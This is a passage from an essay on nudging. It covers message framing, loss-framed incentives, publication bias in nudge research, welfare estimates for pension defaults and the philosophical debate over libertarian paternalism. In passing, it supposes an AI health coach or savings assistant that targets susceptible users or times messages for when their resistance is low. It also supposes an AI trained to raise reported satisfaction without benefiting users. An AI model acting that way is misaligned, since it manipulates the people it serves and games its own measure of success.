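The results for behaviour alone look more promising. Ainiwaer, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Message Framing on Cancer Prevention and Detection Behaviors*, found six trials, with 3,071 participants, that recorded whether people went on to check for cancer. The odds of doing so after a gain-framed message were 0.76 times the odds after a loss-framed one. If 40 in 100 people would act on the gain frame, about 47 would act on the loss frame. The estimate after six months, 0.73, is practically the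 same but less precise, so it does not support the paper's conclusion that the effect fades. There is still reason for caution, because six published trials are very few and the frames made no difference to people's intentions, which is odd if they work by persuasion.

Larger reviews have not found an effect of that size. Gallagher and Updegraff, in *Health Message Framing Effects on Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (2011), reviewed 94 studies of health advice and found no difference between frames for detection. The largest review, *Effects of Positive-Negative Message Framing on Health-Related Attitudes, Intentions, and Behaviors*, covers 350 studies. It found that negative framing had an advantage of 0.08 standard deviations for detection, about as tiny as the one O'Keefe and Jensen found.

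The same review reports a larger difference between cultures. Loss frames did better than gain frames by 0.28 to 0.29 standard deviations in samples from non-Western and collectivist cultures, while gain frames may have done slightly better in Western ones. Studies from different countries also differ in their topics and methods, so culture may not explain the difference. Still, a health service in Seoul or Lagos should hesitate before relying on averages that come largely from American volunteers.

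Gallagher and Updegraff found that gain frames encouraged prevention better than loss frames. The correlation was 0.083, or roughly 54 people in 100 following the advice with a gain frame and 46 with a loss frame. The advantage was clearest for exercise, skin cancer prevention and giving up smoking. However, Latimer, Salovey and Rothman, two of whom were early champions of the theory, discuss a meta-analysis of 93 studies that found an advantage for gain frames only in dental hygiene (*The Effectiveness of Gain-Framed Messages for Encouraging Disease Prevention Behavior*).

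Recent reviews have found no clear advantage for either frame. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of gain-loss framed message on physical activity attitudes*, pooled ten trials with 1,355 inactive adults and found no significant difference between gain- and loss-framed messages in attitudes, intentions or exercise. They rate the certainty of this evidence as low or very low. *Effects of Message Framing on Human Papillomavirus Vaccination*, a review of 19 studies, also found no clear effect on attitudes or intentions. Rothman and Salovey may be right about the direction of the effects, but the effects are probably too small for a clinic to notice if it chose the less effective frame.

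### Paying people to walk

Loss-framed payments have a stronger record, largely because of one trial. In *Framing Financial Incentives to Increase Physical Activity Among Overweight and Obese Adults* (2016), Mitesh Patel and colleagues gave 281 employees of the University of Pennsylvania a goal of 7,000 steps a day for 13 weeks. All of them received daily feedback on whether they had met it. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four groups:

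- The control group received feedback and no money.
- The gain group earned $1.40 for each day they met the goal.
- The lottery group entered a daily prize draw, and could collect a prize only if they had met the goal the day before.
- The loss group had $42 allocated to them at the start of each month and lost $1.40 for each day they missed the goal.

The gain and loss schemes pay the same for the same performance. Over a 30-day month, someone who meets the goal on 20 days earns 20 × $1.40 = $28 in the gain group. In the loss group, they start with $42, lose 10 × $1.40 = $14 for the days they miss, and also finish with $28.

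Participants met the goal on 30% of days in the control group, 35% in the gain group, 36% in the lottery group and 45% in the loss group. Only the loss group differed significantly from the control group. Healio (2016), a medical news site, reported this 15-point difference as a 50% relative increase. But isolating the effect of the framing requires comparing the loss group with the gain group, who could earn the same money, and that difference is 10 points.

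The benefit was also less certain than the main result implies. The loss group averaged about 860 more steps a day than the control group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Once the payments stopped, activity fell and the groups no longer differed. 2 Minute Medicine's *Certain financial incentive programs may promote increased physical activity* reports that between 10% and 18% of the step data were missing during the programme.

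Later trials confirm that payments of this kind can increase walking, but most do not test the framing. *Effect of Gamification With and Without Financial Incentives to Increase Physical Activity* reports a trial with 180 overweight or obese US veterans. Veterans who played a step-counting game with support from friends or family and also stood to lose money walked about 1,200 more steps a day than the control group. The game without the money had no significant effect. After the programme ended, the difference between the group with the financial incentive and the control group shrank to 564 steps a day and was no longer significant.

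A much larger trial, BE ACTIVE, ran for a year with 1,062 people at high risk of heart disease. Fanaroff, Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that loss-framed payments alone added about 490 steps a day compared with the control group. Neither this trial nor the veterans' trial included a group that could earn the same money as a gain, so an ordinary bonus might have worked just as well.

Researchers have tested that comparison many times in studies of pay at work. *A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity* pools experiments in which some workers earned a bonus and others received it in advance and could lose it. The loss frame raised output by 0.33 standard deviations in laboratories but by only 0.02 in real workplaces. The laboratory studies also showed signs of publication bias, the tendency for studies that find an effect to be published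 more often. People may respond differently when they are walking for their own health than when they are doing paid work. But an effect that nearly vanishes outside the laboratory is a good reason not to rest the case for loss-framed payments on a single trial of 281 people.

### What nudges achieve in general

Research on nudging as a whole has followed the same pattern of large early effects and small later ones. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. An effect of that size would put the average nudged person ahead of about 67% of people who had not been nudged. Changes to how options are arranged, such as defaults, had larger effects than changes to information, such as reframing.

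Mertens and colleagues noticed signs of publication bias in their data. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with a statistical method that estimates how many unsuccessful studies are missing. The corrected average effect size was 0.04, which would put the average nudged person ahead of only 52% of people who weren't nudged.

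It is easy to conclude too much from this correction, because it depends on assumptions about unpublished studies and averages over very different interventions. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that some nudges may work well even if the average effect is near zero. Automatic enrolment is a likely example, since it raises pension membership by tens of percentage points.

For *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained the full records of two large American "nudge units", teams that run behavioural trials for government agencies. The records included every trial, successful or not, so the sample did not depend on which trials journals chose to publish. The table compares these trials with those published in academic journals.

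| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 26 | 126 |
| Average rise in take-up | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |
| Rise relative to the control group | 33% | 8% |

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. The rest may reflect real differences, since government agencies face different problems and have less freedom over what they try. The government trials mostly tested letters, emails and similar messages, so they are a poor guide to defaults. Based on these trials, a health service that rewords a reminder can expect an effect somewhat above zero and far below those reported in journals.

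### Anxiety, anger and missed appointments

If loss-framed messages have only small benefits, even small harms could outweigh them. One worry is that these messages make people angry or defensive. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) tested this in a set of meta-analyses. It found no significant difference between gain and loss frames in anger, negative thoughts or reactance (the resistance people feel when they think somebody is trying to restrict their freedom), although the comparisons of anger included only six effects.

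*Encouraging impulsive adolescents attending college to eat more fruit and vegetables* cites earlier research in which loss-framed information tended to provoke anxiety and nervousness, while gain-framed information produced little emotion. A moment's worry may be worth it if a loss-framed letter leads someone to book a test, but a reader who does nothing worries without any benefit. Trials that count only appointments don't measure this harm.

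Framing can also discourage the behaviour it is meant to encourage. Finney and Iannotti ended their mammography trial early because, partway through, only 39% of the women with a family history who received the gain-framed letter had attended, compared with 54% of those who received the standard one. The gain-framed letter was positive in tone, so a message can do harm even without frightening language. The researchers caught the problem because they checked attendance every month, which a hospital that simply rewrites its letters might never do.

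### How much can a small benefit excuse?

Exploiting a person's bias can be defended as helping them only if it actually does. If a reworded letter raises attendance by 1.4 percentage points, it changes what 14 people in every 1,000 do. The other 986 come under the same pressure but do what they would have done anyway.

A public health official might reply that 14 in 1,000 becomes 14,000 in a million, at almost no cost. That is a good argument for sending the letter, but a weaker one for the paternalistic exception, which justifies influencing a person by the benefit to that person. The official can say that each recipient had a small chance of being among the 14, and that a small chance of catching a cancer early justifies one alarming sentence. That may be enough if the sentence is true and relevant, but a 1.4% chance is a weak justification for a sentence that exaggerates the danger or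 arrives when the reader is least able to think clearly.

Using a loss frame is harder to defend than sending the letter. A health service that regards loss framing as even slightly manipulative could use a gain frame, or state both the gains and the losses, and the letter would work almost as well.

Weak effects also make it hard for critics to argue that loss framing overpowers people's judgement, since most people apparently do the same thing whichever version they read. Critics can still object to the attempt, as one might object to a lie that nobody believes, but their complaint is then about the sender's attitude rather than control over the reader. Averages may also hide people who respond strongly, and an AI health coach that adjusted its wording to each user would be searching for those people.

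Patel's step payments are much easier to defend. Participants had volunteered, and they could see the $42 and the rule for losing it. They may not have known that losing $1.40 would bother them more than earning it would please them, but the scheme didn't depend on deceiving them. A modest, temporary increase in walking may be enough to justify the loss framing.

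## How can anyone tell whether the person is better off?

Nobody can observe directly whether a nudge has left someone better off. Economists infer it from what people choose, what they would pay and what they say, but the nudge may have influenced all of these. In the best-studied pension scheme, between 49% and 86% of staff appear to want to be members. Unless the true figure is at the very top of that range, the default keeps some people enrolled who would rather not be members.

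### Which self, and when?

In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein say they aim to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, explains that this standard is meant to limit what a paternalist may aim at, not to answer the charge of paternalism, which he and Thaler accept. For example, an employer who thinks everyone should work until 70 cannot use that opinion to decide what is good for staff who want to stop at 60.

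The standard leaves open when the person should judge. What someone thinks before a nudge may differ from what they think afterwards, and both may differ from what they would think with full information and no biases. In the easy cases these judgments agree. Sunstein imagines a professor, Edna, who thinks joining her university's pension would be a terrific idea but has not got round to it. The university starts enrolling staff automatically, and she is glad. Ted, a smoker who wishes he had never started, quits after the government puts graphic images on cigarette packets. Both wanted the result beforehand and still want it afterwards.

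The economist Robert Sugden, a critic of nudging, accepts that the standard works for people like Ted but doubts that many people think they have a problem with self-control. Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, and 70% agreed that they had one. He mentioned eating, smoking, drinking and saving in the same question, so a yes does not show that someone wants help with a pension, let alone a particular kind of help.

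In other cases the person's judgments conflict. Jonathan likes talking on the phone while driving and would say that warnings against it are not for him. Then a set of vivid warnings puts him off, and now he cannot imagine why anyone would do it. Mary has no prior view about health insurance. She prefers whichever plan her employer puts her in, whether it is a cheap one with limited cover or an expensive one with generous cover.

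Imagining an ideally informed Jonathan probably settles his case, because the danger of phoning while driving is real. It helps less with Mary, who may be fully informed and still like whichever plan she has. Somebody else also has to guess what the ideal version of a person would say, and the guess may just match their own opinion. Sugden (2017), in *‘Better off, as judged by themselves’*, argues that *Nudge* switches between two readings of the standard and would have been less persuasive if it had kept to either. By Sunstein's account, Sugden thinks the reading based on self-control covers few cases, while the one based on hidden preferences is plainly paternalistic.

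### Putting a price on a mistake

An internality is a cost that a person's mistaken choice imposes on them later. The term is modeled on "externality", which economists use for a cost that falls on other people, such as pollution. Economists who take this approach estimate the size of a mistake in money and ask how much of it a nudge removes.

Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *When do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?*, use a simple model of a shopper deciding whether to buy something at price p. With slightly different letters from theirs, the shopper buys if

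v + b + n > p

Here v is what the product is really worth to the shopper, b is how much they overestimate it, and n is how much a nudge changes what they are willing to pay. Suppose a sugary drink costs £1.50. One shopper is willing to pay £1.60 but has overlooked 60p of harm to their future health, so the drink is worth £1 to them and buying it loses them 50p. A warning label that lowers what they will pay by 60p stops the purchase and saves them the 50p. Another shopper has taken their health into account and still values the drink at £1.80. The same label lowers what they will pay to £1.20, so they don't buy the drink and miss out on 30p of value.

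The hard part is measuring b. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, describe several methods. Researchers can observe choices in a setting where the suspected bias is absent, ask people what they want, or look at what experts choose for themselves. Goldin and Reck cite estimates of the share of people saving the right amount for retirement that range from less than 50% to more than 80%. Many people say they wish they saved more, but some economists think people's actual saving shows what they want better than their survey answers do.

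### Trusting the choices that look sound

In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge a person's welfare without estimating the person's mistake. A counts as better for someone than B if they pick A however the options are presented. If their choice changes with the presentation, their choices don't show which option is better for them. But an economist with independent evidence that one of those choices was an error, for example because the person misread the form, can discard it and rely on the others.

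This rule is difficult to apply to pensions because each new employee usually faces only one enrolment system, so nobody sees what the same person would have done under the other. The rule also can't settle the question for employees who would keep whichever default they were given, and they are the people whose membership depends on the default.

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, found a way round the first problem, using records from the company in Madrian and Shea's early study of automatic enrolment. Participation there was 49.1% under opt-in and 85.9% under automatic enrolment, so 14.1% had left the scheme. Goldin and Reck assume that people who go against a default want what they chose. They also assume that nobody is contrary enough to join only when joining takes effort and leave only when leaving does. It follows that 49.1% would be members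 under either system and 14.1% under neither. Among these 63.2%, the share who want the pension is

49.1 / (49.1 + 14.1) = 77.7%

The other 36.8% go along with whatever the employer sets up. What the whole workforce wants depends on what one assumes about them.

| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who want the pension | Share of all staff who want it |
|---|---|---|
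| None of them want it | 0% | 49% |
| They follow the default because they have little at stake | 56% | 69% |
| They want the same as colleagues of similar pay, age, sex and race who go against defaults | 71% | 75% |
| All of them want it | 100% | 86% |

The two middle rows are more believable than the others, and they suggest that most people who enrol because of the default get what they want. The default probably also enrols a substantial minority who would prefer to keep the cash.

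Low-paid employees were the most likely to follow the default. Those earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely than those earning under $20,000 to make the same choice under either system. But among employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000, most of those whose choice didn't depend on the default preferred not to join. The default therefore had the most influence on a group in which fewer people seem to have wanted a pension.

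These employees may have had good reasons, since they often left the company within two years, before they were entitled to keep the employer's contributions. But they may also have been more prone to present bias, in which case some would have made the same mistake under both systems. Goldin and Reck's method cannot detect a bias that affects every choice a person makes.

### Finding the best default

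In a 2015 study, Bernheim, Andrey Fradkin and Igor Popov calculated the best default contribution rate for an employer to set under several explanations of why employees stay with a default. The best rate was nearly the same under each, so an employer may be able to choose a good default without knowing exactly why it works. According to Goldin and Reck's 2020 paper, which reanalyses the data, the best default at the company they describe was 6% of pay, the lowest rate that earned the full employer match.

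Goldin and Reck then widened the comparison to include a rule that makes every employee choose a rate. Their model, like Choukhmane's, includes a cost k of opting out. An employee opts out only if another contribution rate x has a value to them, u(x), that exceeds the default's by more than k. But some of the apparent cost k may be a mistake. An employee might dread the paperwork far more than it deserves, or never think about the pension at all. Goldin and Reck therefore measure the welfare of someone who opts out as

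u(x) − πk

where π is the share of the cost that is real. If π is 1, people are right to avoid opting out. If π is 0, opting out costs them nothing and their inertia is entirely a mistake.

Goldin and Reck estimate that k averages about $2,000 for an employee earning $40,000. If more than 8% of that (about $160) is a real cost, the 6% default is better than making everyone choose. If less is real, making everyone choose is better. This employee earns $160 in a little over eight hours. Filling in the form usually takes less than an hour, though researching the options takes longer. Goldin and Reck suspect that the real cost is below $160.

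But if the whole cost is real, making everyone choose leaves people worse off by 4.4% of a year's pay, compared with each person getting their preferred rate at no cost. With the 6% default, the loss is never more than about 0.5%. An employer with no idea of the value of π should therefore keep the default, even though forcing a choice may well be better. The case for forcing a choice is also weaker if employees who think about their pension still save too little.

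If Choukhmane's much lower estimate of about $250 is right, the real trouble of choosing could make up far more of the apparent cost. Whether he finds opt-in or automatic enrolment better depends on the policymaker's values. Opt-in enrolment is better if the policymaker cares about the future as much as employees do and gives no special weight to the low-paid, because tax breaks and employer contributions already lead people to save too much for old age. Automatic enrolment is better if the policymaker is more patient than employees or puts more weight on low earners. Being more patient could mean correcting for present bias, which employees might welcome, or overruling people who sincerely prefer to spend while they are young, and Choukhmane's calculation cannot be used to tell which.

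### What a nudge is worth to the people who get it

Most trials of nudges measure only behaviour. Allcott and Kessler (2016), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, also measured what a nudge was worth to its recipients. They studied Home Energy Reports, letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours' and offer tips on using less.

The experiment covered 19,929 households that bought gas from a utility in New York State. About half, chosen at random, received up to four reports over the winter of 2014–15. These households then filled in a survey that let them choose between money and another year of reports. A household that preferred four reports plus a $9 cheque to a $10 cheque without reports valued the reports at $1 or more. Other questions let households give up money to avoid the reports. The utility acted on the answers, sending each household a cheque, more reports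 or both.

Households valued another year of energy reports at about $2.80 on average, according to J-PAL's summary, *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*. One in five would have paid at least $9, but 34% did not want the reports even for free. Reminding people that the reports compared them with their neighbours lowered the average value by $0.69. Heavy energy users were more likely to say that the reports made them feel guilty or pressured.

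The reports produced a net gain of $0.77 per household, after accounting for the cost of the programme and the benefits to other people. Evaluations of such programmes usually leave out what households give up to save energy, such as time, comfort and peace of mind. These losses came to about $2.10 per household, and ignoring them would have put the gain at $2.87, almost four times as high. The exact figure is uncertain, since the 2016 draft of the study gave a gain of $0.49.

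Few trials include a survey of this kind, so economists often work out welfare from behaviour alone. *The Value of Behavioral Policies* (List, Rodemeier and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,289 estimates from 610 studies of nudges and price changes, and converts each type of nudge into the price change that would have the same effect. Energy nudges, mostly reports like these, cut household electricity use by an average of 4.75%. A 1% price rise cuts it by about 0.45%, so the nudges have the same effect as a tax of about 11%. By the same method, the average nudge to get a flu vaccination is as effective as making the vaccine free.

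Whether those nudges help the recipient depends on why they work. If a household has overlooked part of what its electricity costs, a report that points out the full cost corrects a mistake and leaves the household better off. But a household that turns off the heating because a letter shamed it might cut its use by the same amount. Shame discourages use as a tax would, without raising any money. In their main estimates, List and colleagues assume that nudges reduce mistakes, which makes a large effect look like a large benefit. Under other assumptions, they still found that taxes and subsidies do more good than nudges in most markets when governments use them on a large scale. Their estimates of how much good the nudges do varied more with the assumptions, and any claim that a nudge helped its recipients depends on those estimates.

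### Some gain and others lose

An average gain can hide serious losses. Suppose a pension default moves 40 of 100 workers who would not otherwise have joined. For 30 of them, membership is worth £200 more than whatever else they would have done with the money. The other 10 have credit card debt, and each loses £400 because money that could have paid off the card goes into the pension instead. The total effect is

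30 × £200 − 10 × £400 = +£2,000

The default produces a net gain although a quarter of the workers it moves are worse off. If each worker in debt loses £700 instead, the total becomes

30 × £200 − 10 × £700 = −£1,000

Participation rises by 40 percentage points in both cases, so an employer who looked only at membership could not tell them apart.

Adding up pounds also assumes that a pound matters equally to everyone. If the workers in debt are poorer and each pound matters one and a half times as much to them, their £4,000 loss cancels out the others' £6,000 gain.

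An overall gain does not compensate the ten workers who lost money, and the paternalistic exception does not obviously cover them, since they got no benefit. Their employer might argue, like the official sending health letters, that each person had a chance of gaining, in this case three in four. That is a fair defence if the employer had no way of finding out who would lose, but a poor one if the employer could have used the joining letter to advise people with expensive debts to consider paying those off first. If all ten had taken that advice, the default would have produced a net gain of £6,000.

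Allcott and colleagues found signs of a similar problem in two online experiments. Participants said how much they would pay for sugary and sugar-free drinks, or to lease more and less fuel-efficient cars, before and after seeing labels about health or fuel economy. The labels reduced demand for sugary drinks and inefficient cars. But the drink labels had the most effect on people who were already less biased, and the effect of the car labels was unrelated to bias.

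In their model, the drink labels did slightly more good than harm when sugary drinks weren't taxed, but the reverse was true when a well-chosen tax already corrected the average mistake. A graphic health warning reduced what people would pay for sugary drinks by more than an enlarged nutrition label did, but its overall effect on welfare was worse. These welfare estimates include costs to the health system as well as to the drinker, and the team had to make strong assumptions to estimate each person's bias. The exact results are unlikely to hold in a real shop, but the experiments show why researchers running a trial need to find out who changed their behaviour as well as how many people did.

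### Is there an inner preference to recover?

Most of these methods assume that a person has a preference that doesn't depend on how the choice is presented. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden challenged this assumption in 2016. As Sunstein summarises their argument, behavioural economists picture a rational agent with stable preferences inside a psychological shell that makes mistakes, and they take what the person would want without those mistakes to be what the person really wants. Infante and his colleagues argue that there is no good reason in psychology to believe in this inner agent. Sugden calls the idea of a latent preference "psychologically ungrounded", in a passage Collins quotes in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*.

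Sunstein illustrates the problem with Gretchen, who knowingly eats high-calorie meals in her employer's cafeteria and enjoys them. When her employer moves the salads and fruit to the front, she starts eating those and enjoys them just as much. She made no mistake in either case, so correcting for mistakes would not reveal which lunch she prefers. The same may be true of some of the 37% of employees who follow the pension default in Goldin and Reck's data. If they have no view about pensions until somebody enrols them, they have no underlying preference for the estimates in the table to capture.

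Sunstein replies that many people do know what they want beforehand, as Edna does. The evidence on procrastination supports him, since a deadline alone got many employees to join a pension they would otherwise have put off. He concedes that when people have no prior preference, the standard may not single out one nudge. For those cases, he suggests studying their welfare directly or finding out what well-informed people pick when they have to make an active choice.

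Hausman makes a larger concession, accepting that people often construct their preferences when they face a choice and that this undermines the idea of a "purified" preference. He defends a different standard for telling whether someone is choosing badly, one that doesn't depend on purified preferences. This avoids the objection, but it may also depart from Thaler and Sunstein's promise that the people being nudged will judge whether they are better off.

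The objection matters least when the options differ mainly in money. A worker who pays 20% interest on a card while earning 5% in a pension with no employer contribution is losing money, and an observer doesn't need a theory of the inner self to tell that the worker would rather not. The objection matters most when people have to weigh spending now against spending in thirty years' time. This is a problem for defenders of pension defaults, because that is the main choice a pension involves.

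### What planners cannot know

Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, two economists critical of nudging, argue that policymakers could not learn enough about people's true preferences even if such preferences exist. To steer people well, policymakers would need to know what people want, how much they differ from one another, how strong their biases are and what they already do to protect themselves. For instance, a worker who knows that she never fills in forms may already have set up a standing order into a savings account. A pension default designed for procrastinators could then make her save too much.

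Crooked Timber's *Nudge and Democracy* (2011) similarly objects that Thaler and Sunstein give ordinary people no way to correct the experts who nudge them, which leaves those experts with "no systematic way of detecting their own errors". Companies lose customers when they misjudge what people want, but a default that relies on inertia keeps people enrolled whether or not it suits them.

One reply is that planners can check. Allcott and Kessler's survey gave households a way to reject the energy reports, and a third of them did. The results could also improve the programme, since Allcott and Kessler estimate that using an algorithm to predict who should receive the reports would double the gain. Planners can therefore detect some errors, though very few employers or governments have run a test like this one.

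Rough knowledge is also sometimes enough for a planner. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov reached nearly the same default under several explanations of inertia, so an employer does not need to know which explanation is correct. Goldin and Reck's threshold requires only a judgment about whether opting out really costs people more or less than $160. Choice data alone cannot settle even that, so Goldin and Reck had to use outside evidence about how long the paperwork takes. Rizzo and Whitman's objection is therefore strongest against a planner who claims to know the best contribution rate for each employee, and much weaker against one who merely avoids setting a default below the rate that earns the full employer match.

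### Approval after the fact

Asking people after a nudge whether they are glad of it may not settle the question, because the nudge may have produced the gladness. Mary would approve of whichever insurance plan her employer chose for her. Thomas, another of Sunstein's characters, is seriously ill and unsure about having an operation. He will be content with his decision whether his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing the operation or by going ahead. Their approval doesn't help anyone decide which nudge to use in either case.

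A little arithmetic shows how much the evidence weakens. Suppose that half of the people in a scheme are better off for being in it, that 90% of those who gain say they approve, and that 30% of those who lose say so too. The chance that someone who approves has really gained is

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

Suppose instead that membership changes how people feel, so that 85% of those who lose also approve. The chance that a member who approves is better off then falls to 51%, barely more than before anyone asked. Yet the survey would look better, because approval would rise from 60% of members to almost 88%. The same thing could happen with an AI system trained to raise its users' reported satisfaction.

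People can come to approve of a bad result without anyone deceiving them. Someone enrolled in a pension sees the balance grow with each statement, but never sees the debt they could have cleared or the holiday they could have taken with the money.

Sunstein defends a modest role for later approval. Asking people afterwards at least rules out some nudges: the new cafeteria layout would have failed the test if Gretchen had disliked the salad. He admits that this is not entirely comforting when the nudge has changed what people want, and recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother. Sugden thinks it is a mistake to say that Thomas's preference changed. In Sugden's version, the doctor directs Thomas's attention to the benefits of the operation. If that is right, Thomas's contentment may mainly reflect which considerations are on his mind.

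Complaints are better evidence than approval for the same reason that Goldin and Reck trust employees who go against the default. An employee who regrets joining a pension does so even though being a member inclines people to approve of it. Approval means more when the person wanted the result beforehand or gave something up for it, as did the households that gave up money to keep their energy reports. An employer choosing between two defaults could also assign new staff to one or the other at random and survey both groups a year later. If both groups are equally pleased, the employer has learned that staff will approve of either default, but not which one is better for them.

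## How do libertarian paternalists defend steering people, and what do critics answer?

Libertarian paternalists give four reasons why institutions may steer people's choices: somebody has to arrange the options anyway, opting out is easy, the steering serves goals people already have, and people make mistakes that others can predict. These reasons make a good case for a well-chosen pension default, but a much weaker one for exploiting a bias when institutions could avoid it. Critics worry about the effects of steering on people's skills, their self-respect and their control over whoever is steering them. One critic, the philosopher Sarah Conly, thinks governments should sometimes compel people openly instead.

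### Somebody has to set the default

Thaler and Sunstein's favourite example is a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes first in the line. She could order the dishes at random or put the most fattening ones first, but Thaler and Sunstein doubt anyone would advise either. They think she should start with whatever is best for the customers. In a longer article from the same year, *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003), they also consider the option opponents of paternalism would prefer, giving customers what they would choose on their own. But if customers' choices depend on the order of the food, they have no independent choice for the director to copy.

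An employer with a pension scheme also has to choose a default. A new employee who returns no form will be either in the scheme or out of it, and Thaler and Sunstein point out that "no law of nature" makes "out" the right answer.

Kelly, in *Libertarian paternalism, utilitarianism, and justice*, accepts that influence is unavoidable but denies that paternalism is. Suppose a cafeteria director has one prominent spot to fill, and can use it for Chilean sea bass, which is healthier, or for a local egg salad, which is better for the environment. Whichever dish she puts there will sell more, but she can choose the egg salad for the environment's sake rather than the customer's. She can learn from framing experiments how strongly each arrangement influences people, but not what to use that influence for. Kelly is right that influence need not be paternalistic, but few people would object to an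 employer putting employees' interests first when arranging their pensions.

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch made a more troubling objection in a 2010 paper that Collins (2018) quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*. They distinguish an arrangement that happens to influence people from one designed to exploit a weakness. Two cafeterias might both put fruit first, one because the fruit is delivered by the nearest door and the other because its manager has read the research. The customers eat the same lunches, but only the second manager has used their habits to get them to do what she wanted. Hausman and Welch say that deliberate shaping "imposes the will of one agent on another", even if an unplanned layout would have influenced people just as much.

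A libertarian paternalist can reply that an employer who keeps opt-in enrolment, knowing that inertia will keep about half of new staff from joining, is also making a deliberate choice. Hausman and Welch concede much of this. They accept that shaping a choice must be permissible when nobody can avoid it, and they think it matters whether the design distorts people's decisions more than they would be distorted anyway. Automatic pension enrolment does well on this test, because inertia also determines whether many employees join under opt-in. The savings assistant that contacts users when their resistance is lowest does badly, because its message has to arrive at some hour but most other hours would distort the decision less.

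Thaler and Sunstein go further than they have to when they suggest moving a cafeteria's desserts to a separate place, so that diners must get up again to fetch one. They defend this as a help to people who would resist temptation if the cake were not in front of them. It may well help those people, but a cafeteria can serve lunch without moving the desserts, so the move needs a justification other than necessity.

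### How much protection is the right to opt out?

Libertarian paternalists rely heavily on the fact that a default forces nobody to do anything. Sunstein and Thaler add that the right to opt out protects against foolish or badly motivated planners, because people can reject a bad plan. They even treat a low opt-out rate as some evidence that a default is good, because it suggests that people are satisfied enough to keep it.

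The obvious objection is that defaults work because people don't opt out, which makes the right to opt out a weaker safeguard. At the employer that raised its default contribution from 3% to 6%, hardly anyone chose 3% unless it was the default. Most of those who stayed at 3% could have switched to a better rate and collected more of the employer's money. Their right to switch helped them very little, and anyone who judged the scheme by how few people opted out would have thought they were content.

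Barton and Grüne-Yanoff (2015), in *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging—and Beyond*, describe two conditions for people to be able to opt out of a nudge easily. People have to know that someone is steering them, and they need enough attention and self-control to resist. The need for self-control, which comes from work by the philosopher Yashar Saghai, is a problem for libertarian paternalists because they justify many nudges by saying that people lack it.

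Goldin and Reck's model gives a rough idea of how much protection the right to opt out provides. Someone who stays with the default may be losing anything up to the apparent cost of switching. A default can do considerable harm before an employee opts out if that cost is $2,000, as Goldin and Reck estimate, but much less if it is $250, as Choukhmane thinks. People who misjudge what a pension is worth to them can lose more than this apparent cost.

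The right to opt out protects people from a default that suits them very badly, but not from a mediocre one. Sunstein and Thaler observe that few customers would accept asparagus-flavoured ice cream just because it was the default, and that a default of putting 30% of pay into savings would go against what ordinary workers want. The German experience supports them, since most of the low-income workers whom the government enrolled in its pension left when they had little to gain by staying. But an employer who sets the savings rate too low can't rely on the staff to correct it.

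### Is saving a means or an end?

Libertarian paternalists say that they help people reach their own goals rather than choosing goals for them. Sunstein (2013), in *The Storrs Lectures*, applies this argument even to fuel-economy standards for cars, which are compulsory. Drivers want to keep their total costs down, but when they buy a car they notice its price more than the price of petrol. A rule that corrects for this oversight serves an aim they already have. Sunstein nevertheless calls the distinction between means and ends "important but troubled".

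Putting £100 a month into a pension leaves £100 a month less to spend now, so how much to save depends on how much the present matters compared with old age, which is a question about ends. A 25-year-old worker might prefer to spend the money on travel and regret it at 65. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff report Francesco Guala and Luigi Mittone's argument that it isn't clear which of these selves is the rational one. They also cite Guilhem Lecouteux, who argues that someone who doesn't see their future self as fully the same person may not be irrational to care less about that self. Sunstein (2024) calls time inconsistency, in which people's priorities change as the moment of choice approaches, a "vexing problem".

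Thaler and Sunstein also judge that saving too little for retirement is usually worse for people than saving too much. That may be true, but an employer who sets a default on this basis has already decided how to weigh employees' well-being in youth against their well-being in old age.

In *The Ethics of Nudge*, the philosopher Luc Bovens (2008) offers a way to narrow the dispute by separating nudges that bring people's actions into line with what they want overall from nudges that do not. A default that overcomes ignorance, inertia or weakness of will is usually the first kind. But someone might think, on reflection, that they already save enough, and still join Save More Tomorrow because next year's pay rise does not yet feel like their money. Bovens compares this to signing a timeshare lease in front of a clever salesperson. The buyer wants the timeshare in one sense, but it doesn't fit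 with anything else they want.

Many employees think they are saving too little, and a pension default often helps them do what they already want. But the default also applies to colleagues who were content with their saving, and for them it may promote an end they do not share. To defend the default for this second group, libertarian paternalists have to rely on the right to opt out.

Hurd (2024) argues in *Fudging Nudging* that libertarian paternalism is a contradiction. She thinks it is really welfare utilitarianism, which no libertarian can accept because it sacrifices a person's liberty whenever doing so would produce more welfare overall. Sunstein and Thaler reply that autonomy has some weight of its own, but that it would be "fanatical" to let it override everything else when people remain free to opt out. They disagree about whether liberty requires only that people have options or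 also that nobody exploits their weaknesses when they choose. Someone who thinks liberty requires only options has little reason to object to a pension default.

### Predictable mistakes

The last of the four arguments is that people often choose badly, and in ways researchers can predict. Sunstein and Thaler compare an inexperienced investor to a chess novice playing an expert, who would obviously benefit from a few hints. Their best evidence comes from an experiment by Shlomo Benartzi and Thaler. The researchers showed employees the range of retirement incomes they could expect from three portfolios labelled A, B and C. One was the employee's own, and the others matched the average and the median choices of their colleagues. Only 20% preferred their own portfolio to the median one.

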